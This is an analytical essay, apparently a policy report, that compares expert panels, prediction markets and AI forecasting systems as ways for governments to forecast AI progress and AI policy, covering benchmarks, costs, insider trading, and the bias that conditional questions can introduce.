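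Neither the tournament nor LEAP is a fair test of an elite panel at its best. Good Judgment's method depends on frequent updates, dropping old forecasts and giving more weight to people with good records. LEAP mostly collects one answer per question and reports the median. Its FrontierMath forecasts were a year old when AI reached 94%, and a panel that updated weekly would have raised them much sooner. Updating would not have helped much with the METR forecast, which was out of date within three weeks.

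Forecasts can also be misreported. A reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* thanks the institute for correcting its description of one result. Panellists had estimated what share of the panel would choose each scenario for AI progress, but the report had presented those estimates as the probabilities of the scenarios.

The forecasting record will grow slowly. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes the tenth wave, whose forecasts on subjects such as life expectancy and wealth will take years to check.

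### The revisions of November 2026

Forecasters who specialise in AI have also been surprised. The AI Futures Project is a small research group known for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress published in 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate later raised to about 75%. The group's forecasts then turned out to be too slow.

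They forecast the arrival of a "superhuman AI researcher", an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. In August 2026, the member who expected this soonest gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. By November, all of them thought it would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*).

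The main reason was a report in which METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4% even in their most aggressive model.

Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reports that Sentinel, a forecasting group that watches for global catastrophes, similarly moved its expected date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

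These revisions are weaker evidence than they look. METR's range for Anthropic's rate was 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, so a large change in the forecasts came from one quite uncertain estimate. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects revisions by several other prominent people in response to the same report, along with the views of many sceptics. Because the revisions all respond to one report, together they amount to roughly one piece of evidence.

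The direction of the changes is more informative, because a forecast that already uses everything known should be as likely to move one way as the other. The AI Futures Project moved its forecasts towards earlier dates in April, slightly in August and sharply in November. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had barely changed in August. Three moves in the same direction would happen by luck one time in four. Between LEAP's first and eighth waves, the average superforecaster's rating of AI's likely impact by 2040 also rose, by 0.39 on a ten-point scale, and the average expert's rose by 0.20. Together with the missed test scores, this suggests that human forecasters have generally adjusted too little to news about AI, though the forecasts for 2027 and 2028 could still turn out to be too early.

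### What the markets offer

AI markets are a small part of Kalshi and Polymarket. Asterisk counted dozens of them, with about $25 million traded in total. US interest-rate markets had more than $1 billion in trades.

Many of the contracts that exchanges list are of little use to governments. Kalshi's "Best AIs this week?" contracts depend on Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, and a week is too short for any government to change policy in response. Writing in Asterisk, the builder of Google's internal prediction market, a self-described optimist about the method, thinks these AI markets are too poor in quality to help anyone choose a supplier or a regulation.

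More money might not make contracts this short more accurate. In the same analysis, more trading went with greater accuracy among markets that lasted at least 90 days, about a quarter of the sample, but had no clear relation to accuracy among shorter ones. Long contracts, though, are the ones that tie up traders' money.

Policy markets are larger, but trading is concentrated in a few famous questions. Asterisk found 1,710 of them with $1.42 billion in trading, including $145 million on whether the US would ban TikTok. The median policy market drew about $30,000 in 2025. An AI export rule might become as famous as the TikTok ban, but a technical standard for testing models almost certainly wouldn't.

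Markets seem weakest at forecasting rare harms, judging by Kalshi's markets on COVID-19, which drew an average of only $8,000 each. A week before the Omicron variant arrived, traders in one of them put the chance that German cases would exceed 35,000 at 3%, and cases did exceed that number. Asterisk concludes that markets help people follow risks already in the news but don't detect new ones, because a story has to be big before it attracts traders.

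Kalshi, Polymarket and Manifold seem to have no published accuracy scores for AI questions alone. The nearest evidence is the Tel Aviv group's study of a million forecasts, which found that the platforms' probabilities were too high for events in technology. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) gives the horizons as hours to years. Markets thus seem to have overestimated how much would happen in technology, while panels underestimated progress in AI. Both can be true because many technology questions are about whether a company will launch something by a deadline, and launches often slip, while test scores have been rising faster than people expected.

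Metaculus, the prediction poll open to anyone, has longer-range questions. On *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021), open since March 2021, 284 forecasters at one point gave a median date of April 2026 for an AI gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad, with the middle half of the distribution running from February 2025 to March 2028. This forecast isn't directly comparable to the superforecasters' 2.3%, though it looks far better. The Metaculus question is harder to satisfy because it requires an open-source system, but its forecasters had the advantage of being able to keep updating after the 2022 tournament ended.

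Alexander (2026) thinks AI forecasting systems have made both panels and markets less necessary. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander complains that markets and Metaculus cover only a small set of questions of general interest, and that their rules for settling questions often trip people up. Manifold lets users write their own questions, but they trade play money, so a specialist has little financial reason to research an obscure one.

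### People who already know the answer

AI questions are unusually exposed to insider trading, because a few hundred employees may know a launch date or a test result weeks before anyone else. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if a laboratory releases a model this month trades at 40 cents, and an employee knows that the launch is about 95% likely. Buying 10,000 contracts at an average of 50 cents would cost the employee $5,000 and bring an expected profit of $4,500. The trade makes the price more accurate for people watching the market, but the profit comes from traders who had only public information, including any who had researched the question well.

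Those traders will then offer worse prices or leave. Bartlett found that informed trading moved Kalshi prices more in markets tied to a single name, which is a bad sign for AI contracts because most of them are about one company or one model. A government that wants outside specialists to research AI companies would be asking them to bet against the companies' own staff.

Insiders can also influence the outcome they are betting on. An engineer who has bet against a release this month might argue for another week of testing. A contract on a security breach would reward someone for causing the breach, or for keeping quiet about it until they had bought enough. These dangers hardly arise with interest rates, because no single trader can change the decision. Suspicious bets like those before the 2025 Nobel Peace Prize would also be harder to trace in a company of thousands than in a committee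 of a few people.

A panel doesn't pay anyone to leak, but it has less inside knowledge. That matters because, in Todd's comparison, the leaders of AI companies were the most accurate group after allowing for a small, steady exaggeration. What they said would happen in six months generally happened in six to eighteen months. They could see unreleased models, and they had an interest in sounding optimistic. A panel can use their public statements, discounted for exaggeration, but not what they keep private.

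### Does the lead on interest rates carry over?

The panels' lead over markets seems most likely to carry over to official decisions. A regulator's intentions are partly public, and superforecasters seem to have been good at reading statements and procedure carefully. But when they forecast interest rates, they could start from a futures price and learn from dozens of similar decisions. Most AI rules have no deep market, and there is no comparable set of past decisions to learn from. No published test compares a panel with a market on AI laws or export rules, and LEAP's question about restricting a release may not settle for years. It is a reasonable guess that a panel would have a modest advantage, mainly because the market on a typical rule would have so little money in it.

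The lead probably matters less for company actions. Market prices may be better in the last days before a launch, when insiders are trading, but a panel could still do better months ahead. The only scores available come from the survey of 421 people, whose median forecasts that OpenAI's three ratings would rise were 60%, 30% and 65%. All three rose, which gives an average Brier score of 0.515 on the 0-to-2 scale, slightly worse than the 0.5 for saying 50% each time. Some respondents had expected OpenAI to avoid admitting to higher risks, and some had expected laboratories to avoid reporting high scores on the hacking test Cybench, the test score the group underestimated most. These three questions are weak evidence that outsiders misjudge what companies will disclose.

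Superforecasters' skill at geopolitical forecasting didn't make them better than AI specialists at predicting AI capability milestones in 2022, and neither group beat a trend line. That may be changing. In April and May 2026, the median superforecaster expected an AI to manage eight-hour software tasks at 80% reliability by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert. Panels underestimated the pace of progress, but markets might have done the same. It's hard to tell, because hardly anyone seems to have traded contracts on questions such as a model's FrontierMath score two years ahead.

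Scores do little to distinguish forecasters of AI incidents. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), experts put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030. LEAP defines a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. If none occurs, a forecaster who said 0.3% scores 0.00002 and one who said 3% scores 0.0018. That difference in scores is less than a tenth of the superforecasters' average lead over Polymarket at one central bank meeting, even though a tenfold disagreement about the risk could change a government's whole policy. Smaller incidents give more information, but their scores have the same bias. If a panel gives a serious accident 15% and a market gives it 8%, the market will score slightly better nearly every time, and the panel will score much better on the rare occasion when the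 accident happens.

Choosing forecasters by their record on easier questions doesn't solve this. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on the 38 settled short-range questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk.

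## AI forecasting systems as an alternative to both

Expert panels have been slow to recognize how fast AI was advancing, and markets on most AI rules hold little money. A government could instead get forecasts from an AI system. These systems produce a forecast in minutes for a few dollars, and the best now forecast short-range questions about as well as the best people. Their accuracy without access to market prices is much less clear.

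### How a system produces a forecast

A forecasting system is a large language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, plus software that collects information for it and combines several of its answers. *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the dozens of simple systems that Metaculus runs to compare models. The software searches the news and puts a summary into a prompt of about 30 lines, together with the rules for settling the question. Metaculus also instructs the model to write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one way each answer could come about, and reminds it that good forecasters lean towards the status quo. The model then gives a probability. The software repeats this five times and combines the results.

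Repeated runs reduce noise, much as averaging a panel does. But all five runs use the same model, so they share any mistake that comes from its training.

Other systems do more at each step. The system from the company Cassi AI breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for information on each, and discards old or irrelevant results. Several models then make forecasts, and another model uses their reasoning to produce a final number. This extra work seems to matter more than it used to. Metaculus' best simple system fell from 2nd of 96 in its tournament in the second quarter of 2025 to 14th of 134 that autumn and 18th of 173 in spring 2026.

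Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking a system from the company FutureSearch how likely it was that the rate of common colds would halve by 2040. The system answered 7% after five minutes, citing 212 sources, at a cost of $8. A human team could have cost tens of thousands of dollars and taken weeks. A system from another company, Preseen, gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%, depending on how she read the question. Nobody will know until 2040 whether any of these forecasts was close.

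### Ten professionals against ten bots

Since 2024, Metaculus has compared AI systems, which it calls bots, with ten professional forecasters in six tournaments. It chooses the professionals for their records on its site. In spring 2026 both teams answered the same 99 questions. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it, while the bots answered in the last hour and a half and could not see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus picked the ten bots by their scores on other questions, so luck on these 99 could not get a bot onto the team.

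On a yes-or-no question, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. The professionals' lead is

100 × ln(p_professionals / p_bots)

where each p is the probability the team gave to the outcome that occurred. The final column below shows what the average lead would mean on a question where the professionals gave the right answer 60%.

| Season | Professionals' lead | 95% range | Bots' probability |
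|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | 11.3 | 0.7 to 21.8 | 54% |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | 8.9 | −1.0 to 18.8 | 55% |
| First quarter 2025 | 17.7 | 7.0 to 28.3 | 50% |
| Second quarter 2025 | 20.0 | 11.4 to 28.6 | 49% |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 | −2.4 to 4.9 | 59% |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 | about −6 to 7 | 60% |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives a p-value of 0.935 for the summer lead, which implies a standard error of about 3.2 points. The summer range in the table is based on that standard error. The professionals could still be six points ahead or behind. The large fall in their lead between mid-2025 and early 2026 is much better established than the summer tie.

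Nine of the ten professionals individually beat every bot in spring, and four did in summer. They could see one another's forecasts, though, so each person's forecast already reflected the group's opinion.

Wilson also reports that a median of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points in summer, while the best ten trailed by 0.26. In the Good Judgment tournament, a small selected group of people also beat a large one. In spring, bot teams of two to ten did about equally well, and larger teams did worse. A median weights all bots equally, so weighting them by past accuracy might recover some of the lost accuracy.

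Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, an open contest of about fifty questions a season. Metaculus forecasters had put the chance of a bot winning the summer 2026 Cup at 15%, according to Astral Codex Ten. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville 2026) reported that on 20 August a bot was leading and bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville was working with Preseen at the time. The news agency AFP reported that AI systems finished first and second.

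Rankings in open contests can make a bot look more skilled than it is. A simple system using Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet came 33rd among 1,130 people in the spring Cup. Metaculus' own review, *AI Forecasting in 2026*, notes that it also came 33rd among the 54 who answered more than three quarters of the questions.

### The dispute over ForecastBench

ForecastBench is the Forecasting Research Institute's ongoing test of AI forecasters. Half the questions in each round come from data series, such as share prices and economic statistics, and half come from Polymarket, Manifold, Metaculus and another forecasting platform. In July 2026 the institute announced that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* gives p-values of 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.15 and 0.16 for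 two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. Finding no significant difference doesn't show that the systems are as accurate as superforecasters.

Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, reports that the best AI systems score 68.8 on the benchmark's index and superforecasters score 68.9. Ordinary people average 62.8, and language models with no special tuning score over 61. A forecaster would score 50 by always answering 50%, and 68.9 by giving the right answer a probability of 68.9% every time.

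Good Judgment objected later that month that the human scores came from a single exercise in July 2024. The superforecasters had worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas the company's own panel works in teams and updates its forecasts. It also objected that some of the supposed market questions, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, could be settled from a sports database and were unlike anything a decision-maker would ask.

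The institute doesn't appear to have published a separate reply. In its July announcement, it had already acknowledged that the baseline was old and that the statistical method for comparing 2024 answers with current ones grows less reliable over time. It also said the results were more consistent with a tie than with an AI lead. It promised a new round with superforecasters in autumn 2026, but Good Judgment expects a round run in the same way to have the same flaw.

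FutureEval mostly avoids the problem of an old baseline because its professionals answered the same questions as the bots in the same weeks. The professionals could also talk to one another, and the bots still came very close to matching them in 2026. In July, Good Judgment cited Metaculus' professionals as leading "by a large margin", which was true of the 2025 results but not of the 2026 results published since.

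The objection about questions is stronger. FutureEval's questions settle within months. It also scores only one forecast per question, so it doesn't test the steady updating over weeks that Good Judgment's panel relies on. Neither benchmark gives much evidence about forecasting a regulator's decision two years away.

### How much comes from the market price

Each ForecastBench market question includes a price that the organisers recorded ten days before forecasts are due. Good Judgment noted that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices the model had seen. A model could get that result by repeating the prices with small changes.

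*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) used the benchmark's scoring rule to measure how much forecasters add to the market price. On market questions, the institute subtracts the market's squared error from the forecaster's, so matching the market gives a score of zero. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, beating the market by 0.022 and 0.017 respectively on the 0-to-1 Brier scale.

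This test is harsher than it looks because the institute uses the market's price on the day forecasts are due, which is more accurate than the older price in the question (0.077 against 0.084, where lower is better). Copying the older price would therefore score slightly worse than zero. But 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries (75%) did no better than copying it.

The institute also ran its own simple models twice on the same questions, once with the price and once without.

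| Forecaster | Index score on market questions |
|---|---|
| Always 50% | 50 |
| Simple models without the price | 51.5 |
| Simple models with the price | 68.1 |
| The price itself, copied exactly | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

Without the market price, the simple models' forecasts were almost useless, and with it they were still less accurate than the price alone. These models lacked the search tools of better systems, so the results are not a fair estimate of what a government could buy today. They show that a respectable score can come almost entirely from the market price.

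A forecast can match the market price without being copied from it. Half the market questions had a price within five points of 0% or 100%, where any sensible forecaster would agree. The superforecasters saw the prices too, and one of them wrote that a price of 36% was "about right". On this evidence, the best AI system and the best people both improve on the market by similar, fairly small amounts.

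### The Financial Times test

The Financial Times tested an AI forecasting system on Federal Reserve decisions from November 2024 onwards, with controls meant to stop it from knowing what happened afterwards. The AI did about as well as the futures market, and superforecasters did better than both.

The system's explanations of its forecasts suggest why it tied. According to Good Judgment, it reported having "relied heavily on market-based trackers" for the April 2026 meeting. A week before the September 2025 meeting, it used FedWatch and Polymarket as its starting points. For a time it put the probability of a cut below 90%, lower than both the market and the panel did.

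The test covers at most 14 scheduled meetings, and the fullest public account of it comes from a company competing with the AI. Still, Financial Times columnist Harford also describes the AI as no better and no worse than the market. One would expect a tie, because the AI starts at the market price and rarely moves far from it.

### Questions with a market and questions without one

For a government, a system that copies prices adds little where a good market exists, because officials can read the price themselves. Its results can also make it look like a better forecaster than it is. A program that only copied Polymarket would have finished only slightly behind the superforecasters on the central bank meetings that Karvetski compared, despite having no forecasting ability.

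Its accuracy on those meetings is also very weak evidence of how well it would forecast a question such as whether a regulator will publish a testing standard by June, which may have no market price to copy. To test this, a government would have to score the system on questions with no market, or block its access to prices and see how far its accuracy falls. If results vary from question to question as much as they did in FutureEval's spring tournament, about 100 questions would usually be enough to detect a five-point lead, equivalent to putting 60% rather than 57% on the right answer. Detecting a two-point lead would take about 650. AI regulators don't make that many decisions in a year, so most of the questions would have to come from agencies in other fields.

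Some questions that matter to policy may be harder for AI systems than the benchmarks suggest. For example, an official considering a licensing rule wants to know how passing it would change the chance of a serious accident. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on such conditional questions about a year ago and found that it did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to expect gradual improvement but think AI still trails top superforecasters on conditional questions.

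AI progress is another weak spot for these systems. In summer 2026, Alexander writes, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. In November a mathematician at Anthropic used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and the community behind Lean, a proof-checking language, certified the proof. One miss at 5% could be bad luck, but the panels also underestimated AI progress. Language models learn from human writing, so they may well share this tendency.

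### When the forecaster's maker has a stake

FutureEval's spring questions included whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by mid-March and whether the US government would be treating Anthropic as a supply chain risk on 1 May. Of the ten highest-ranked outside developers who answered a survey, nine used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in their final forecasts. They were therefore using an OpenAI model to forecast both OpenAI's own plans and a government measure against OpenAI's main rival.

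There is no evidence that any company has biased its model's forecasts, but a small bias would be almost impossible to detect by scoring. Suppose the true chance of a serious accident at a company is 8% and its model says 4%. The forecast is half the true risk, but the error adds only 0.0032 to the expected Brier score on the 0-to-2 scale. Such a bias could also be unintended, because training a model to be careful in what it writes about its maker might be enough to cause it.

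A better check is to ask models from several companies about all of those companies. If, across many questions, each model gives its own maker a lower chance of an accident than the other models do, the government has reason to suspect bias. A single difference is weak evidence of bias, because a model may have learned more about its maker than the other models have.

Combining models from different companies would also limit the damage if one model became unavailable. After the US order on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026, a foreign ministry that used only those models would have lost its forecaster overnight.

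Firms that sell forecasts can have a stake too, because some of them trade. A founder told Astral Codex Ten that his system had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Such a firm could bet on a question a government had asked it before delivering its forecast. Its trades would also move Kalshi's prices toward its forecasts, so comparing AI with the market later would partly mean comparing the system with itself.

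## Which forecasting arrangement governments should fund for AI

Governments have paid for forecasting experiments for decades. Most attracted many forecasters and cost little compared with an intelligence budget, but few officials came to rely on them, so they were easy to close. A government that wants to monitor AI needs accurate forecasts that its officials will use.

### What governments have tried

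The best-known failure is the Policy Analysis Market, which DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, commissioned from a small company, Net Exchange. Hanson's *The Policy Analysis Market (and FutureMAP) Archive* gives an insider's account. Traders would have forecast military activity, political instability and economic growth in eight Middle Eastern countries. They could also have bet on combinations of events, such as how moving American troops out of Saudi Arabia would affect stability there and the price of oil.

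DARPA's contract provided $100,000 for a first phase and $750,000 for a second, including $50,000 to subsidise traders. The team planned about a hundred basic markets, so each would have received roughly $500. If these had been simple yes-or-no markets with an automated market maker, a trader who corrected a price from 50% to 60% could have expected to earn about $15.

The market never opened to the public. On 28 July 2003 two senators complained that the government was planning to let people bet on terrorist attacks, and the secretary of defence cancelled the whole programme the next morning. Hanson calls the complaint false, though the project's website did show the assassination of Yasser Arafat as a sample contract. The episode shows how quickly a public market can politically embarrass the ministry that pays for it, but it is not evidence about accuracy.

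Later programmes asked people for probabilities instead of bets. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) started Foretell in 2020 to make short-range forecasts useful for long-range policy. CSET described a few ways that US–China relations and technology might develop over five years, then linked forecasts of near-term trends to each scenario.

In January 2022 Foretell joined INFER, a larger programme run by a University of Maryland laboratory and the software company Cultivate Labs. US policymakers would choose its questions, according to *Foretell Now Part of INFER Program Supporting U.S. Government Policymaking* (Russell, 2022). But the government did not pay for it. Open Philanthropy, a charitable grant-maker, recommended $7,993,780 over two years for two platforms.

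RAND, a research organisation, took over in 2024. In that year's review, RAND (2024) counted 124 questions and 32,565 forecasts. For one set of questions, on China's ability to make the machines that print advanced chips, RAND's researchers compared the crowd's answers with those of RAND's own analysts. Fifty forecasters whom the organisers had picked for their track records consistently beat the rest of the crowd.

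People were still forecasting on the site in December 2025, but RAND has since closed it. The archive lists 409 questions, of which 298 have scores. We could have learned something about long-range forecasting from many of the other 111. For example, one question listed in RAND's *Forecasted Questions* asked whether the US or the UK would give tax incentives to companies whose AI models pass an independent security audit. It was due to stay open until January 2029, and the crowd had put the chance at 20%. Most of what a government wants to know about AI involves questions like this, which can easily take longer to resolve than a two-year grant lasts.

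The British government has run its own programme, Cosmic Bazaar, for longer. It began in April 2020, and a year later it had 1,300 forecasters from 41 departments and several allied countries, according to The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar*. Only about 200 forecast regularly. They used public information to answer the 30 to 40 questions open at any time, and their only reward was a place in the rankings. By 2023 there were 2,000 forecasters, and INFER (2023) announced that the two programmes would ask their crowds identical questions, including some about AI. Neither appears to have published the results.

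In August 2024 the Cabinet Office (2024) advertised for a company to supply and run an off-the-shelf crowd forecasting platform. This suggests the government is still interested in crowd forecasting, though the notice doesn't mention Cosmic Bazaar. In *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods*, Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen (2022) present Cosmic Bazaar as a model for the US, mainly because so many people took part. Outsiders can't judge how accurate its forecasts are because its scores haven't been published.

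### Why officials seldom used the forecasts

Ciocca and colleagues think the earlier American programmes stalled because their organisers had no particular user in mind, policymakers found the benefits hard to see, and research money ran out before any agency was ready to take over the cost. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Collaborative Intelligence*, also cites internal politics, and notes that the intelligence agencies' tournaments favoured questions that were easy to write and settle, which often made them less relevant to policy.

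Institutions have also made little use of prediction markets. Asterisk found no hospital system or public health body that used Kalshi's COVID-19 markets, and reports that a decade of well-calibrated forecasts from Metaculus has had minimal effect on institutions.

Ciocca and colleagues interviewed 25 policy experts and former analysts about what they would use. Most wanted forecasts given as percentages. When the interviewers asked what "moderately likely" meant, most answers fell between 50% and 75%, and official US intelligence standards define "likely" as anything from 55% to 80%. The interviewees also wanted to know who had made a forecast, what evidence they had used, and what evidence pointed the other way. On average, they put the chance of the US government adopting a crowd forecasting platform within five to ten years at 74%. That could still happen, but RAND's closure makes that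 estimate look optimistic.

No AI institute or ministry appears to have announced a standing panel or market for AI forecasts, though some may buy forecasts privately. The UK's AI Security Institute has a mission similar to a forecaster's, to minimise surprise from rapid advances in AI, but it pursues this by testing AI models and researching their risks. Stotles' *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities*, a listing on a procurement site, records a £5 million contract with Rethink Priorities UK. Charitable money supports much of the public forecasting of AI, including the $1,071,000 over two years that Open Philanthropy recommended for the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of AI experts.

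### What 100 questions would cost

A government has five main options. It can commission an elite panel, set up a panel of officials with security clearance, subsidise a public market, run an open tournament with prizes, or use AI systems and pay people to check them.

Few prices are published, and they cover different things. On a page reproduced by Longterm Wiki, the charity evaluator GiveWell reports paying $72,000 toward a set of Good Judgment forecasts on global health funding, half of the $144,000 total. A Metaculus employee, commenting on an essay about AI markets, put the prize pool for an open tournament on AI and jobs at $35,000.

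The estimates below are for 100 questions, each open for a year, with everyone's time valued at $75 an hour. The panel has 20 members, about the number Atanasov and colleagues thought could cover 100 questions. Each member answers 70 of the questions and spends three hours on each, including updates.

| Arrangement | What the money buys | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioned elite panel | 4,200 hours | $315,000 |
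| Cleared panel | The same hours from officials | $315,000, plus a secure site |
| Subsidised public market | An automated market maker with b = 10,000 | At most $690,000 |
| Open tournament | Prizes | $35,000, plus the host's costs |
| AI systems and people | Three systems, each run weekly at $8 a question, and an hour's checking per question each month | $215,000 |

Every option also needs someone to write and settle the questions. At ten hours each, that adds $75,000.

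The figure for the market is the maximum cost. If every market opened at 50% and traders moved it to an accurate 70% or 30% before trading stopped, the sponsor would lose about $82,000 on average. At an accurate 90% or 10%, the loss would be about $370,000. A subsidised market could therefore cost less or more than a panel. The sponsor learns the cost only afterwards, which is awkward for a ministry with a fixed budget, though the ministry can set aside the maximum.

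Building a new platform raises costs. The INFER grant works out to about $19,500 for each of the 409 questions in RAND's archive, including those from before the grant, while the panel in the table costs $3,900 a question, including the writing. The comparison isn't like for like, because the INFER grant also paid for software and for work with thousands of forecasters. Still, a government that only wants forecasts should probably rent a platform.

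### How the five options compare

Commissioned panels have the best record of accuracy on official decisions, though the evidence comes mainly from interest rate forecasts. Crowds of AI enthusiasts have forecast AI test scores better than panels have, and an open tournament could attract them. AI systems are nearly as accurate as professional forecasters on questions that settle within months, and markets do well on events that recur often and attract money. But few of the AI questions that matter to a government are of either kind.

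There is hardly any evidence on panels whose members have security clearances and state probabilities. Secret reports might help them a lot in forecasting a foreign government's plans for AI and very little in forecasting a public rule-making process. The reports might also distract them. One official interviewed by Ciocca and colleagues complained that coworkers treat classified information as gospel, and another thought that experts, who would dominate a classified platform, are the least likely to foresee sudden changes.

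| Arrangement | First answer to a new question | Reasons | Secret material | Easiest way to distort it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioned panel | Days | Written by members | Only for cleared members | Influence the choice of members |
| Cleared panel | Days | Written by members | Yes | Pressure from superiors |
| Subsidised market | Hours or weeks, depending on interest | None | No | Buy contracts |
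| Open tournament | Days or weeks | Often | No | Enter many accounts |
| AI systems and people | Minutes | Long, but perhaps not what produced the number | Only on secure computers | Bias from the model's maker |

Market prices come without reasons, which is a serious weakness because officials asked for them. A minister who sees a price fall from 40 to 25 cents can't tell from the price why it fell. Forecasters on the RAND platform and its predecessors, by contrast, wrote 183,752 explanations for 200,901 forecasts.

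Legal limits are also mostly a problem for markets. A real-money market needs an authorized exchange, and some countries would treat it as gambling. The Policy Analysis Market's designers considered running markets inside government agencies but dropped the idea, partly because of legal problems with conditional payments between agencies. Panels and free tournaments avoid most of these problems.

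### Markets paid for by AI companies and donors

*We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts* (Fradkin, Jabarian and Koh, 2026) proposes that AI laboratories, large technology companies and philanthropists pay for markets on what AI will do to the economy. The contracts would cover the number of people employed in each occupation, and wages, one, two and five years ahead. A student choosing a degree or a ministry planning retraining could then look up the forecast for an occupation such as bookkeeping.

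They think such markets are missing because traders are reluctant to enter a market with no other traders. Sponsors could solve this by taking both sides of the contracts themselves, or by paying people who post good offers to buy and sell, which Polymarket already allows.

Fradkin and colleagues set four conditions for a contract: the answer must be checkable, the data series must continue, no trader should be able to move the outcome, and people must care enough to trade. Official employment statistics for about 830 American occupations meet the first three. Contracts on what AI "caused" fail the first, because nobody can observe the economy without AI. Fradkin and colleagues' contracts would therefore forecast employment, not AI's effect on it. Those forecasts are enough for a student, but not for an official who has to decide whether AI caused a fall in employment.

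Contracts on AI test scores would be useful alongside contracts on employment. If traders expected AI's abilities to improve rapidly but employment to change little, the two prices together would show that they expected companies to adopt AI slowly.

I think lack of attention is a bigger obstacle than lack of funding. A market on a technical rule or on one occupation needs people who will research it for years, and unemployment contracts have so far failed to attract them. Fradkin and colleagues believe the reasons are fixable, but they don't know how much sponsorship would produce accurate prices. It would be worth testing this on a small scale before anyone commits millions.

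A laboratory that sponsors the market would also have a say in which contracts exist, and might prefer contracts on growth to contracts on accidents. A reader of the essay pointed out that a few big sponsors with similar views could produce a confident price that contains little new information. A government could reduce both risks by choosing the questions itself and accepting company money only through a common fund.

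### What a conditional question measures

Officials mostly want to know what effects their own choices would have. Forecasters can try to estimate these with a conditional question, which asks for the probability of one event if another happens, such as the chance of a serious AI accident by 2028 if the legislature passes a licensing rule. In a market, traders buy a contract that pays $1 if the rule passes and the accident happens, and refunds them if the rule doesn't pass. A second contract works the same way but refunds traders if the rule passes. The difference between the two prices doesn't necessarily equal the effect of the rule.

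That reading can be badly wrong, because the events that lead a legislature to pass a rule also affect the risk. Suppose there is a 30% chance that alarming evidence about AI will come out before the vote. If it does, legislators will be much more likely to pass the rule, and an accident will be more likely whatever they do. Suppose also that the rule cuts the risk by a third whether or not the evidence comes out.

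| | Chance | Rule passes | Accident with the rule | Accident without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming evidence | 30% | 80% | 20% | 30% |
| No alarming evidence | 70% | 10% | 4% | 6% |

In 100 such futures, the rule passes in 31, 24 of them with alarming evidence. Accidents happen in about 5.1 of those 31, or 16%. The rule fails in the other 69, 6 of them with alarming evidence, and accidents happen in 5.6 of those 69, or 8%. Perfectly accurate markets would therefore price an accident at 16 cents if the rule passes and 8 cents if it fails. A minister who compared the prices would conclude that the rule doubles the risk.

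Panels and AI systems have the same problem if they answer the question as written. An organiser can get the right comparison, 20% against 30%, by adding the evidence to the condition and asking about the rule separately for each case. But this takes four questions instead of two and assumes that the organiser knows what will sway the legislators. Waiting until just before the vote also helps, since the price should then reflect most of the evidence that legislators have, but it leaves little time to redraft the rule.

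Choosing at random would remove the bias. No legislature will pass a licensing rule at random, but an agency with enough inspectors for only half the AI companies on its list could randomly choose which to inspect first. The difference between the forecasts for the two groups would then estimate the effect of the inspections.

Conditional markets also pay researchers less. With b at 10,000, a trader who corrects a price from 50% to 60% in an ordinary market expects to earn about $200. If the contract counts only if a rule passes, and the rule has a 31% chance of passing, the expected profit falls to about $62, and the trader's money is still tied up in the meantime. Asterisk reports that Metaculus has tried conditional questions, but they were not very popular with users or forecasters.

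Some conditions on a forecast are harmless because they only narrow the question. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes a three-hour workshop on whether a project led by the US government would be the first to build an AI that speeds up AI research tenfold. The forecast assumed that someone in the US would build such an AI first, by 2035. Six professional forecasters gave an average of 28% and five experts on AI policy gave 40%. Nobody was trying to measure the effect of the assumption, so these figures can be read as ordinary conditional probabilities. A workshop like this is a cheap way to get a forecast with reasons, though with eleven people the gap between the two groups could easily be chance.

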